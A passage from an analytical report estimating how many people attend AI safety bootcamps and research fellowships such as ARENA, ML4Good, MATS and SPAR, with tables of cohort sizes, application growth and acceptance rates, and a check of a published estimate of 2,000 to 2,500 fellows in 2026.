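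| MLAB 2 | August–September 2022 | Gap | About 40 | Gap | Gap |
| REMIX | Mostly December 2022 and January 2023 | Gap | 30–50 | Gap | Gap |
| ARENA 1 | Before May 2023 | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| ARENA 2 | May–June 2023 | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| ARENA 3 | Early 2024 | Gap | Gap | 11 | Gap |
| ARENA 4 | September–October 2024 | About 350 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| ARENA 5 | Between October 2024 and June 2025 | About 330 | Gap | 28 | 28 |
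| ARENA 6 | September–October 2025 | About 280 | Gap | 27 | 27 |
| ARENA 7 | January–February 2026 | About 370 | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| ARENA 8 | May–June 2026 | Gap | Gap | 26 | Gap |
| ML4Good, UK | March 2024 | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| ML4Good, UK | August–September 2024 | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| ML4Good, Germany | September–October 2024 | Gap | Gap | 25 | Gap |
| ML4Good, Singapore | September 2025 | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
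| ML4Good, four camps | April–June 2026 | Gap | About 20 each | Gap | Gap |
| ML4Good, two camps | September–October 2026 | Gap | About 20 each | Gap | Gap |

ARENA's third to eighth runs had 154 participations in total. Surveys suggest that almost nobody drops out, unlike in BlueDot's courses. ARENA surveyed all 29 participants in the seventh run on its last day, and for the fourth, fifth and sixth runs it reported final ratings from the same number of people as took part. Six of the 29 people in the seventh run skipped the optional week and attended for four weeks instead of five.

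The Redwood figures are much weaker, because two of the three come from announcements Redwood published before the programs began. MLAB had 68 participations in 2022 if it filled every place. In its announcement of REMIX, Redwood said it expected to accept 30 to 50 people, which would bring the total to between 98 and 118. Some people may have attended both programs, but there is no way to tell how many without names.

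The ML4Good rows are incomplete. The table has only one technical camp for 2025, although ML4Good planned 12 camps that year. Some of the evidence comes from participants rather than organisers. The March 2024 camp is listed on the basis of one participant's account, *Experience Report—ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp*, and the figure of 25 people in Germany comes from another's, *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*.

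### Why cohorts stay small

Bootcamps could fill many more places than they offer. ARENA received 280 to 370 applications for each of its fourth to seventh runs and accepted roughly one in eleven. ML4Good typically gets 130 to 150 applications for a camp, interviews about 40 people and takes 20.

The supply of teachers is the first limit on how many people bootcamps can train. ARENA's participants work through coding exercises in pairs, so a cohort of 28 has 14 pairs. Each pair gets stuck in a different place, so someone who knows the material has to be in the room. ML4Good usually has one teacher and two to four assistants for about 20 people, though its German camp had five assistants for 25. It has found that two experienced assistants can manage about 20 people but two new ones would struggle. Many suitable teachers already have jobs in the field. ML4Good invites them to teach as a change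 from their normal work, which is easier to arrange for an eight-day camp than for a five-week one.

Space is the second limit, since each extra participant at a residential bootcamp needs a desk and a bed, as well as meals. Several participants in ARENA's fourth run complained about maintenance problems and long commutes from their accommodation, and some found that this affected their learning. For the seventh run, ARENA housed everyone in one building near the office instead of renting scattered flats. This cost slightly more, but participants liked it and ARENA plans to keep doing it.

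Larger camps don't seem to be cheaper per person. An average ML4Good camp costs about €30,000 for 20 participants, or €1,500 each. One camp planned for 30 people had 26 and cost about €40,000, or roughly €1,540 each, because a bigger group needs a bigger venue and more assistants. This is only one comparison, and costs vary a lot between countries, but it gives organisers little reason to prefer one camp of 40 to two of 20.

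ARENA tripled its cohort once, from 11 in its third run to 33 in its fourth, after moving into a larger office and replacing its single teaching assistant with a rotating group. Since then the cohort has stayed between 26 and 33, even when applications reached their highest level, and ARENA has grown by holding runs closer together. It had 44 participants in 2024, 55 in 2025 if the fifth run took place that year, and another 55 in the first half of 2026.

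By 2025, ML4Good had expanded from France to Switzerland, Germany, the UK, Brazil, Colombia and Italy. A participant's *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* describes what was apparently its first camp in Asia, and the 2026 schedule added camps in South Africa and Canada. ML4Good asks people to apply to the camp in their own region, partly to reduce travel and partly so that participants get to know others nearby.

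### Estimating attendance from planned places

For a program without attendance records, a rough yearly total is

participations = camps that take place × places per camp × share of places filled

ML4Good announced four technical and two governance camps for April to June 2026. Its autumn schedule has two of each. At about 20 per camp, the ten camps would have about 200 places, about 120 of them at technical camps.

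This simple estimate assumes that every camp runs and fills up. Each cancelled camp would take about 20 off the total. Empty places are harder to notice, because the camp still appears on the schedule. One ML4Good camp had 26 people for 30 places. If all six technical camps filled at that rate, they would have 104 participants instead of 120. If one of the six was also cancelled, there would be 87, and the original estimate would be 38% too high.

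ARENA's seventh run is a useful test of the method because its planned and actual numbers are both known. ARENA had 30 places and selected 34 people, but nine of them couldn't come. It then admitted four people who had done well in earlier rounds but couldn't attend then, for a final cohort of 29. The number of planned places was therefore one too high as an estimate of attendance, and the number selected was five too high. Organisers who keep a reserve list can fill nearly all their places even if a quarter of the people they select can't come.

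ML4Good appears to keep a similar pool of accepted applicants. Its *Autumn '26 Re-application* form is for people who passed selection for a past camp but could not attend. Someone who turned down a place in April and came in September would have received two offers but attended only once.

The estimate may also be too low. ML4Good expected to add a camp in East Asia after publishing its autumn dates, and it may have advertised others separately. Cohorts sometimes exceed 20 people, as in Germany, and an average of 22 instead of the rounded 20 would add 12 to the technical total.

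The technical and governance bootcamps in South Africa may also have been a single bootcamp, since their dates are identical. ML4Good lists them separately but describes each of its bootcamps as divided into two tracks. If one group of 20 was split between the two tracks, the yearly total would be 180 instead of 200.

### People who did ARENA elsewhere

ARENA publishes its exercises online, and other groups teach from them. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, helps run CAMBRIA, a bootcamp that follows the ARENA curriculum. MAIA's *Get Involved* separately lists "ARENA, with hired TAs" as an activity for members. *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* describes a two-week course in summer 2025 that included ARENA material. None of the participants in these programs went through ARENA's own selection in London, but they could reasonably say that they had done ARENA, or at least part of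 it.

One such course with a headcount is TARA, a part-time program that meets on Saturdays for 14 weeks. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* reports that 46 people applied and 21 joined the first cohort, after paying a deposit of 150 Australian dollars meant to discourage them from dropping out. Covering all of ARENA's material at that pace would have taken 25 weeks, so the organisers chose the core topics and used the last three weeks for projects. The cohort was about three-quarters the size of an ARENA cohort, which suggests that outside courses could double the number of people learning the curriculum in a classroom. Two similar courses a year would add 42 people to ARENA's 55.

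These sources do not measure the total number of outside users. TARA counted its own participants, and ARENA's impact reports cover the people it hosts in London. MAIA and the Oxford organisers describe their courses but give no attendance figures. People who study alone are even harder to count, because the material is free and many may try only a few exercises. Participants in ARENA's seventh run estimated that they would have needed about nine weeks to learn all of it unsupervised.

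In 2026 ARENA moved its exercises to a new website, partly to serve independent learners and outside programs, and it intends to add user accounts and progress trackers. Accounts could eventually give a better count of learners, but only of those who sign in. That count could still be inaccurate, because a student group might share an account or one person might open several. The organisers would also need to decide how much work counts as completing the course.

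Whether to count local courses that use ARENA's material depends on which total someone wants. An "ARENA" entry on a LinkedIn profile may refer to a student group's course, so counting profiles could overstate ARENA's own intake. A total for the whole field that left out the people at CAMBRIA, TARA and Oxford would understate how many attended a technical bootcamp. Each local course needs its own row, with its length and attendance. ML4Good has also adapted some of ARENA's exercises, but it selects and teaches its own participants, so they are already counted under ML4Good.

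### The total for 2026

ARENA's two runs in the first half of 2026 have attendance records, and ML4Good's six technical camps have planned dates and sizes. The planned column below assumes all six camps ran with 20 people each. The low estimate assumes five camps ran, each with the same share of places filled as the camp that had 26 people for 30 places. The high estimate assumes ML4Good added a technical camp in East Asia and all seven camps had 25 people, as in Germany in 2024.

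| Technical bootcamps in 2026 | Low | Planned | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, January–February | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| ARENA, May–June | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| ML4Good | 87 | 120 | 175 |
| **Participations** | **142** | **175** | **230** |

A reasonable estimate for these two organisers is therefore about 175 participations, with a range of roughly 140 to 230. ML4Good's four governance camps would add about 80 if they filled, and another ARENA run in the autumn would add nearly 30. The estimate also leaves out CAMBRIA and other local bootcamps because their 2026 attendance is unknown. The field's total for technical bootcamps is probably above 175 participations.

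The number of new entrants is lower than total attendance. Someone could attend both ML4Good and ARENA in the same year, and some ARENA participants go on to MATS, where they are counted again as research fellows. ARENA also doesn't consider itself a true entry-level program, and three participants in its seventh run were already AI safety researchers.

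## MATS cohorts and applications

The MATS research fellowship, which some ARENA participants join afterward, lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows work 40 hours a week, mostly in Berkeley, with a smaller group in London. They meet their mentors for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager weekly. A funded extension adds 6 to 12 months. MATS once stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, so older documents call the participants "scholars".

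| No. | Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pilot, from late 2021 or early 2022 | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| 2 | Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | About 94 |
| 3 | Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | Gap |
| 4 | Summer 2023 | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| 5 | Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 429 |
| 6 | Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | 1,184 |
| 7 | Winter 2024–25 | Gap | Gap | 878 |
| 8 | Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1,454 |
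| 9 | Winter 2026 | Gap | Gap | 1,296 |
| 10 | Summer 2026 | 120 planned | 100 planned | 2,210 |
| 11 | Autumn 2026 | Gap | Gap | Gap |

MATS calls Summer 2022 its first full-scale program, which implies a smaller pilot before it. MATS says it accepted 33% of applicants that summer, so 31 fellows would mean about 94 applicants. The next cohort's numbers come from MATS's *Winter 2023*, and those for Summer 2024 come from its alumnus profile *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*. MATS reports 98 fellows for Summer 2025. The Summer 2026 figures are less reliable because MATS announced them before the program began.

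MATS numbers its cohorts in some documents and names them by season in others. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) describes that winter's program as the fifth, and MATS's admissions data identify Summer 2026 as the tenth. These numbers fit two cohorts a year, which would make Summer 2024 the sixth. *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, a set of slides by MATS's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, supports this numbering. It lists Tsvi Benson-Tilsen among the mentors of cohort 6, and Rapoport's profile places Rapoport with the same mentor in Summer 2024.

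### The 213 scholars

MATS supported 213 scholars and 47 mentors over its first five programs, according to the abstract of a talk Kidd gave at the Technical AI Safety Conference on 5 April 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Ryan Kidd* preserves a copy of the conference page, and Kidd's *Talks & Presentations* gives the date of the talk.

The three cohorts with known sizes account for 152 of the 213, which leaves 61 for the pilot and Summer 2023 together. Rocket and colleagues put the program at about 60 scholars. If Summer 2023 was that large, that leaves almost nobody for the pilot. Some fellows returned for a second cohort, and the total may count them only once. Thomas Larsen, for example, took part in both Summer 2022 and the following winter, according to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. The total may also leave out the pilot's participants, although Kidd's count of programs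 reaches five only if it includes the pilot.

Even the figure of 63 participants for Winter 2023–24 depends on when participation starts. Neel Nanda, one of the mentors, admitted 30 people to a month of remote training and took 10 of them into the research phase. The figure excludes the other 20, as well as 14 people who audited the training knowing they couldn't continue. Counting both groups would raise the cohort to 97.

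MATS may not always have distinguished trainees from alumni in the same way. Its homepage includes a testimonial from a trainee from the previous winter who told Rocket and colleagues that he hadn't got into the in-person phase. He may have joined a later cohort, but the alumni totals could also include some people who only did the training.

### Filling the gaps from alumni totals

MATS's running totals give rough sizes for the missing cohorts. In January 2026, Kidd's interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* put the number of alumni at 446. MATS gave 527 in May, when it invited applications for Autumn 2026, and 631 in August.

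About 45 of the 446 people remain for Winter 2024–25 after subtracting the 213 scholars, the 90 from Summer 2024 and the 98 from Summer 2025. The total then rose to 527, so Winter 2026 probably added 81 people. It rose by another 104 from May to August, 16 fewer than the 120 fellows MATS had planned for that summer. Some places may have gone unfilled, or some returning fellows may already have been in the total.

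These estimates assume that each total includes every cohort that had finished by then. If the totals count unique alumni, the estimates are also minimums for attendance. The estimate of 45 looks low compared with the preceding cohorts of 63 and about 90. An error of 20 in any of the earlier figures would put it off by the same amount.

### Growth from summer to summer

*How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers completed applications for MATS cohorts 6 to 10. The analysis is unsigned, but it almost certainly comes from MATS staff or someone working for them, because its author refers to "how we're selecting", works from individual application records and offers advice on the next round.

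Winter rounds attract fewer applications than summer ones, so comparing consecutive cohorts mixes the season with the trend. Applications fell by 26% from cohort 6 to cohort 7, rose by 66%, fell by 11% and then rose by 71%. Comparing summer with summer removes most of this effect. To put periods of different lengths on the same footing, the table uses

annual growth = (applications at the end ÷ applications at the start)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

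| Start | End | Applications | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Summer 2025 | 1,184 to 1,454 | 23% |
| Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | 1,454 to 2,210 | 52% |
| Summer 2024 | Summer 2026 | 1,184 to 2,210 | 37% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Winter 2026 | 878 to 1,296 | 48% |
| Summer 2024 | Winter 2026 | 1,184 to 1,296 | 6% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Summer 2026 | 878 to 2,210 | 85% |

The last two rows use the same data as the others but compare summer cohorts with winter ones. Growth is close to zero when measured from a summer to a winter, and more than double the summer average of 37% when measured from a winter to a summer. A trend line through all five cohorts gives growth of 39% a year, so the summer average is a fair description of the published counts. However, those counts may not measure the same thing each year.

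### Two acceptance rates for Summer 2025

For Summer 2025, MATS has reported accepting 4.3% of everyone who submitted a first-stage application and about 7% of those who completed every stage. The higher rate almost certainly uses the 1,454 completed applications as its denominator, since the 98 fellows were 6.7% of that total. The 4.3% rate would imply about 2,280 first-stage applicants, of whom roughly 800, more than a third, never finished applying.

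It is plausible that so many people dropped out, since mentors used to set their own questions and tasks. For Winter 2023–24, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 10 hours on a small open research problem and show him their progress. Someone could easily have filled in the general form and stopped after seeing that task.

The difference between the two rates casts doubt on the 52% growth to Summer 2026. MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time that summer, and its count of 2,210 includes 212 applicants it rejected at the first stage, who can't have completed every stage. The closest figure for the previous summer is therefore the 2,280 first-stage applicants, not the 1,454 completed applications. On that basis, applications fell by about 3%.

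The figure of 2,280 is an estimate. Rounding alone allows anything from about 2,250 to 2,310. MATS may also have calculated its rate from offers instead of fellows, and since some people decline offers, the number of first-stage applicants would then probably be higher. The 52% is therefore poor evidence that more people wanted to join MATS in 2026 than in 2025.

The same problem affects the acceptance rate for Summer 2026, for which 126 applicants, or 5.7%, received offers. Getting in seems to have become slightly easier when that rate is compared with the 4.3%, which is the better match, but harder when it is compared with the 7% for Summer 2025.

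### Kidd's growth range

Kidd has said that applications grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year. The summer counts grew by a factor of 1.23 in the first year and 1.52 in the second, an average of 1.37. Only the second-year figure is within his range, and it depends on the change in what MATS counted.

Comparisons among cohorts 6 to 9 are safer because MATS used the older admissions process for all four. Applications grew by a factor of 1.23 between the two summer cohorts and 1.48 between the two winter cohorts. Adding each year's two cohorts gives 1,613 applications for 2024 and 2,332 for 2025, which is growth by a factor of 1.45. The 2024 total includes the 429 applicants that Rocket and colleagues reported, who may not all have completed every stage.

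The lower end of Kidd's range therefore fits some of the data, and the upper end fits best when growth is measured from an early date. Applications tripled from Winter 2023–24 to Winter 2026, growing by a factor of 1.74 a year. From Summer 2022, when there were an estimated 94 applicants, to Summer 2026, the factor was about 2.2 a year, which is higher because the program started so small.

Forecasts of application numbers depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. If applications grew at Kidd's rates for two more years, they would rise from 2,210 in Summer 2026 to between 4,300 and 6,400 in Summer 2028. At the 23% growth recorded between the summers of 2024 and 2025, they would reach about 3,300.

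### Applicants' education

The same analysis reports applicants' education, but its text doesn't match its table. According to the text, the share with a bachelor's degree has grown and the doctoral share has shrunk modestly. In the table, the bachelor's share falls from 44% in cohort 6 to 35% in cohort 10, while the doctoral share rises from 20% to 28% by cohort 9 and then drops to 8%.

The sudden drop in the doctoral share is probably a recording problem. The education-level shares for cohort 10 add up to only 75%, compared with 98% to 101% for earlier cohorts. MATS left applicants with no recorded education level out of the table, so about a quarter of the Summer 2026 pool seems to be missing. If all the missing applicants were at doctoral level, the doctoral share would be 33%, the highest in the series.

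The commentary also wrongly describes cohort 10 as about twice the size of cohort 7, when the ratio is 2.5. In its companion analysis of the admissions stages, MATS calls Policy & Strategy the second-largest track, with 445 applicants, although the Theory track had 687. The application counts are more reliable, since the 2,210 for cohort 10 exceeds the 2,203 in the companion analysis only because it includes seven duplicate entries.

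### More places, then more cohorts

Funding can limit the size of a cohort regardless of how many people apply. In Winter 2023–24, MATS couldn't afford as many scholars as its mentors wanted, so its executive team decided how many each mentor could have. Cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour paid for about 18 extra places, more than a quarter of the cohort. Without the cut, MATS would have accepted about 45 scholars from the same applicants.

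From Summer 2024 to Summer 2026, the published application count rose by 87%, while places rose by about a third, from 90 to 120. The number of mentors rose from 40 to 100 over the same period, so the average number of fellows per mentor fell from more than two to 1.2. For Summer 2025, MATS accepted 57 of the 115 people who offered to mentor. It seems to have used the additional mentors mainly to widen the choice of projects, since the number of fellows grew much more slowly.

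The biggest change in 2026 was an extra cohort, the first autumn program, which MATS announced as part of a move to three fellowships a year. MATS's *Autumn 2026* gives the program's dates as 28 September to 4 December, and the next winter cohort begins on 19 January 2027.

The table estimates the number of fellows per year and counts each winter cohort in the year when most of its research phase took place. The 2023 total includes an assumed 60 fellows for Summer 2023, and alumni estimates fill the later gaps. The range of 80 to 120 fellows for Autumn 2026 is an assumption based on the previous two cohorts.

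| Year | Cohorts | Estimated participations |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Pilot and summer | 31, plus the pilot |
| 2023 | Winter and summer | About 118 |
| 2024 | Winter and summer | About 153 |
| 2025 | Winter and summer | About 143 |
| 2026 | Winter, summer and autumn | 265–321 |

The low total for 2026 uses the 104 new alumni for the summer cohort, and the high total uses the 120 planned fellows. The increase in participations from 2025 is 85% to 124%. Without the autumn cohort, it would have been 29% to 41%, for a total of 185 to 201, so that cohort accounts for about two-thirds of the growth. The apparent dip in 2025 is much less certain than the growth in 2026, because it depends on the low estimate of 45 for Winter 2024–25.

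An extra round inflates yearly applications in the same way. MATS expected Autumn 2026 to attract at least as many applications as the summer. If it did, the year's three cohorts received at least 5,716 applications, about 2.5 times the 2025 total, even if no single round grew that fast. The number of people applying will have risen by less, because MATS encourages rejected applicants to reapply and lets them reuse answers from earlier 2026 rounds.

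The number of applicants in 2026 also depends on how the year is defined. The application deadlines for Summer 2026, Autumn 2026 and Winter 2027 fell on 18 January, 7 June and 6 September 2026. A count by deadline would include Winter 2027 applicants, while a count by start date would include Winter 2026 applicants instead.

### Extensions and returning fellows

Fifty scholars applied for an extension after Winter 2023–24, and MATS had accepted 36 of them when the retrospective came out. Counting those 36 as new participations would inflate the 2024 total of 153 by about 24%, not including anyone who continued after the summer.

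MATS's numbering makes it easy to mistake an extension for a new cohort. MATS labelled the extension that began in April 2024 as 5.1. Jesse Hoogland's profile on the homepage lists him in "MATS 3.0 and 3.1", which is one cohort and its extension.

Extensions affect how many people are at MATS at one time. An Autumn 2026 fellow whose extension starts in December and lasts a year could still be there when an autumn cohort begins in 2027. A count of everyone active in each calendar year would include that fellow in both 2026 and 2027, but a count of new participations should include them only in 2026.

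Returning fellows are harder to allow for because their number is unknown. If they account for the whole difference between the 120 fellows planned for Summer 2026 and the 104 new alumni, they made up about 13% of that cohort. The true share is probably lower, since some places may have stayed empty. Someone who returned after a year or more would still count as a unique participant in each year, so subtracting all returning fellows from the 2026 total would remove too many people.

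## The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, from spring 2026, Weronika Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships during the year. If she is right, the estimated 265 to 321 participations at MATS in 2026 would be between a tenth and a sixth of the field's total. She also guesses that people finishing policy and governance fellowships number in the "mid-hundreds" each year.

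Zurek has a master's degree in applied psychology and joined the AI safety field in January 2026 through Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley. She had been in the field for four months when she published the review, and she asked more experienced people, including Ryan Kidd of MATS, for comments.

Zurek gives no source or calculation for the 2,000 to 2,500. Just before it, she attributes her acceptance rates to her own unpublished research, and the number of graduates presumably comes from the same work. In late August 2026, the review still described this research as "coming soon". Readers therefore can't tell which programs she included, whether she counted places or people, or whether someone who took two fellowships counts twice. Her companion list from May, *Hiring landscape in AI safety*, doesn't provide these details because it collects public sources.

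Without Zurek's method, the best way to check her estimate is to add up the programs one by one. The tally below counts people who finish in 2026, because she refers to graduates.

### SPAR's two rounds

SPAR, the part-time remote program, affects the total more than any other program. It offered 46 projects in spring 2025. For that autumn, it advertised more than 80 and expected to accept over 200 mentees. According to an organiser at MATS, it accepted about 300, roughly three times as many people as a MATS cohort. By the end of the round, it had more than 90 projects (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025, *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13*).

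The next round ran from 16 February to 16 May 2026. SPAR listed 137 projects for it, three times as many as a year earlier, but did not give the number of mentees. For the autumn round, the forecast of 200 people for 80 projects works out at 2.5 per project, and 300 people for 90 projects works out at 3.3. At those rates, the spring round would have had between 343 and 457 mentees.

SPAR's organisers said in January that they would probably not run another round until the autumn. The autumn 2025 round held its closing event on 13 December, so a round on the same schedule in 2026 would finish within the year. It would add 300 people if it was as large as the previous round, or none if it was cancelled or ran into 2027.

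These figures are for people accepted, some of whom will have left before the end. If SPAR kept about 89% of its mentees, as AI Safety Camp's ninth edition apparently did with its team members, about 620 of 700 mentees over two rounds would finish.

### The full-time fellowships

Pivotal runs a nine-week research fellowship in London and planned for about 25 people in its June to August 2026 cohort. Its seven earlier cohorts produced 129 alumni, an average of 18 each. One of its organisers said it grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The 38 probably covers more than one cohort, since a single cohort in 2026 was smaller. The summer cohort's name, "2026 Q3", suggests there was another earlier in the year. Two cohorts of 25 would give 50 places in 2026.

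ERA lists 26 fellows for winter 2026, and its *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 others. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, names 28 people in *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, ten of them senior fellows with long careers in areas such as government, the military or academia. The IAPS list doesn't give their hours, and at least one fellow was also working for another organisation that summer, so treating all 28 as full-time may be an overestimate.

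Anthropic's four-month fellowship is probably the largest full-time program after MATS. In a call for applications that closes on 18 October, Anthropic reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025. That is about 120 a year if they were spread evenly over about 20 months. More could finish in 2026 if cohorts have grown, but 160 finishing that year would leave only about 40 for 2025.

Some well-known programs publish their dates but no cohort size:

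- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) ran a full-time fellowship in London from 8 June to 28 August, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. It also runs a winter fellowship, which one of the 2026 IAPS fellows had recently completed.
- LASR Labs ran a recent cohort from about July to October, according to *Programs Directory*, a personal list of AI safety programs.
- Constellation, the Berkeley research centre that runs Astra, began its first 2026 cohort on 5 January and ended it on 31 March, with an extension until June. Only two of the fellows were on the fieldbuilding track, which Zurek took.

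The second Astra cohort started in September and runs until February 2027, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, so its fellows won't graduate in 2026. Neither will the fellows in OpenAI's new program, which OpenAI (2026) scheduled from 14 September to 5 February. A count by start date would include both groups.

### Adding up the programs

For GovAI, LASR Labs and Astra, the central estimate assumes 26 people per cohort, the average of Pivotal's summer cohort, ERA's two cohorts and the IAPS cohort. The low estimate uses 15, Pivotal's number of places in 2024. The high estimate uses 50, which is a guess.

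| Program | Cohorts finishing in 2026 | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Winter, summer, autumn | 265 | 293 | 321 | Estimated |
| Anthropic Fellows | Several | 100 | 120 | 160 | Estimated from a published running total |
| Pivotal | One or two | 25 | 50 | 50 | Published for summer; the other cohort assumed |
| ERA | Winter, summer | 50 | 50 | 50 | Counted from fellow lists |
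| IAPS | One | 28 | 28 | 28 | Counted from a fellow list |
| GovAI | Winter, summer | 30 | 52 | 100 | Assumed |
| LASR Labs | One | 15 | 26 | 50 | Assumed |
| Astra | January | 15 | 26 | 50 | Assumed |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Published dates |
| **Full-time programs** | | **528** | **645** | **809** | |
| SPAR | Spring | 343 | 400 | 457 | Estimated from the number of projects |
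| SPAR | Autumn | 0 | 300 | 457 | Assumed |
| AI Safety Camp | January–April | 160 | 160 | 160 | Estimated from the number of projects |
| **Part-time remote programs** | | **503** | **860** | **1,074** | |
| **All** | | **1,031** | **1,505** | **1,883** | |

The central total of about 1,500 participations is 500 below the bottom of Zurek's range and 1,000 below the top. Even the high estimate is below 2,000. But the table covers only the programs with the best records or the best-known names, so smaller fellowships could make up the difference.

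*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post updated in September 2026, includes a grid of programs by level and subject. The top two levels list about 15 other research or policy fellowships, including PIBBSS, Horizon, Talos and the summer fellowship of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). The post describes the placements, which were made with an AI model's help, as "somewhat vibes based", so the grid is more useful as a list of names than as a classification. If each of the 15 programs had 26 fellows in 2026, they would add 390 people and bring the total to about 1,900. They would need an average of 33 fellows each to bring the total to 2,000, and 66 to bring it to 2,500.

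AISafety.com's directory lists more than 60 fellowships. If these include all ten programs with graduates in the table, there are at least 50 others. An average of ten people at each would bring the total to 2,000, and an average of 20 would bring it to 2,500. Those are small cohorts for this field, but some programs on the list may not have run in 2026, and others may train people for work other than research.

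The lower end of Zurek's range therefore looks plausible. The upper end is right only if nearly all the smaller programs ran, with cohorts almost as large as Pivotal's or ERA's. The tally and her estimate may both count some people more than once.

The central estimate assumes an autumn round of SPAR, a large remote program. Without that round, the estimate falls to about 1,200. Counting fellows by start date instead of end date would have a much smaller effect, adding perhaps 52 people from two full-time programs, the OpenAI cohort and Astra's second cohort.

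### Full-time programs only

SPAR and AI Safety Camp provide 860 of the 1,505 participations in the central estimate, or 57%, and SPAR alone provides nearly half of the total. Far fewer than 2,000 people leave their jobs or degrees for a few months of research.

Programs known or assumed to be full-time account for about 650 people (roughly 530 to 810). If the 15 other fellowships from the grid, counted at 26 people each, are all full-time too, the total is just over 1,000. If Zurek's total is right and every program missing from the table is full-time, subtracting the 860 part-time participants leaves 1,140 to 1,640. This range is an upper bound, because some of the missing programs are probably part-time.

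A typical SPAR project takes 65 to 260 hours over 13 weeks, while a ten-week MATS fellowship takes 400 hours. In hours of work, 700 SPAR mentees are equivalent to 114 to 455 MATS fellows.

One commenter objected to the rejection post's grid because it puts SPAR and AI Safety Camp on the same level as ERA. The commenter divided the programs into part-time unpaid ones, competitive full-time paid ones and a more elite group above them. That division is more useful than a single count of "fellows" for measuring how much research training the field provides. A single count is still useful because a student who spends ten hours a week on a SPAR project may later apply for the same jobs as a full-time fellow.

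### The governance programs

Zurek found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy and governance work. She couldn't give an exact number because some take governance mentors only occasionally and others overlap with another subject. If her guess of a total in the mid-hundreds means 500 people, the average program has about 25 to 33, close to the 28 at IAPS and the 25 at Pivotal.

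The programs in the table provide a partial check. IAPS has 28 governance fellows, and GovAI would have 52 on the assumption above. At ERA, 34 of the 50 fellows in 2026 were in the technical governance and AI governance groups, which brings the total to 114. To reach 500, the remaining 12 to 17 fellowships would need an average of 23 to 32 people each, which is plausible.

SPAR could supply many of them instead. More than 30 of its roughly 80 projects in autumn 2025 were on AI policy. If that share held in 2026, around 260 of 700 mentees would have worked on policy, more than twice as many as at IAPS, GovAI and ERA together. Zurek doesn't say whether her guess includes these mentees.

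It is also unclear whether the 2,000 to 2,500 includes the governance fellows. She gives that figure when discussing technical careers, but warns that writers on hiring sometimes use "research" to include law and policy. If the two groups were separate, the field would have about 2,500 to 3,000 fellows, and at least 2,000 of them would have to come from technical programs. Without the governance fellows at IAPS, GovAI, ERA and SPAR, the tally is about 1,130, so the shortfall would grow from 500 to nearly 900. The program counts therefore fit better if the 2,000 to 2,500 already includes governance.

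### What low acceptance rates show

Fellowships accept a small share of applicants. Pivotal, for example, typically accepts around 3%. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* describes rates under 5% as very common and offers a calculator for deciding whether an application is worth the time.

These rates describe applications, and one person can make many. If nobody takes more than one place,

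share of applicants who get a place = acceptance rate × average applications per person

Suppose ten fellowships each have 30 places and receive 1,000 applications, so each has an acceptance rate of 3%. If 10,000 different people each applied once, 3% of them got in. If the same 1,000 people applied to all ten, 300 of them got in, or 30%. The programs' own figures would be the same in both cases.

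The number of applications per person is unknown, but applicants have reasons to make several. The blogger yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS for winter 2026, including 13 on questions from particular mentors and four on the general form, and got no offer. yeedrag recommends taking care over the general form because most fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can copy their answers. Pivotal has since shortened its main form so that it takes most people under an hour. One reader of the calculator post was already making as many applications as they had energy for.

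Rejected applicants also add to the number of applications when they apply again. The rejection post compares letters from more than 20 organisations, nearly all of which advise people to reapply in the next round. About a quarter of applicants to MATS in summer 2026 had applied before. Someone who is rejected twice and then accepted lowers the average acceptance rate across the three rounds, even though they eventually get in.

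Acceptance rates are a poor guide to the number of people who want to enter the field, because one person can apply several times. If every program accepted 3% of applications, 2,000 fellows would imply about 67,000 applications, which could come from 67,000 people applying once or about 13,000 applying five times each. The 3% figure is also too low for some of the largest programs. MATS, for example, made offers to 5.7% of its applicants in summer 2026.

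A reader of the calculator post thought that fellowships were becoming more competitive every year. A co-author disagreed, guessing that acceptance rates had stayed largely constant for about two years because places had grown with interest. The co-author cited Pivotal, which grew from 15 to 38 places. If Pivotal accepted 3.5% of applicants in both years, its applications must have risen from about 430 to nearly 1,100. The co-author thought that the best applicants had probably become more exceptional, but that the standard for the last person admitted had stayed roughly the same.

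MATS's acceptance rate partly supports this, since it fell only from about 7.6% of completed applications in summer 2024 to 6.7% a year later. The much steeper fall from 33% in 2022 came mostly before the period the author had in mind. The number of places at Pivotal is evidence that supply grew, but it doesn't show how applications changed.

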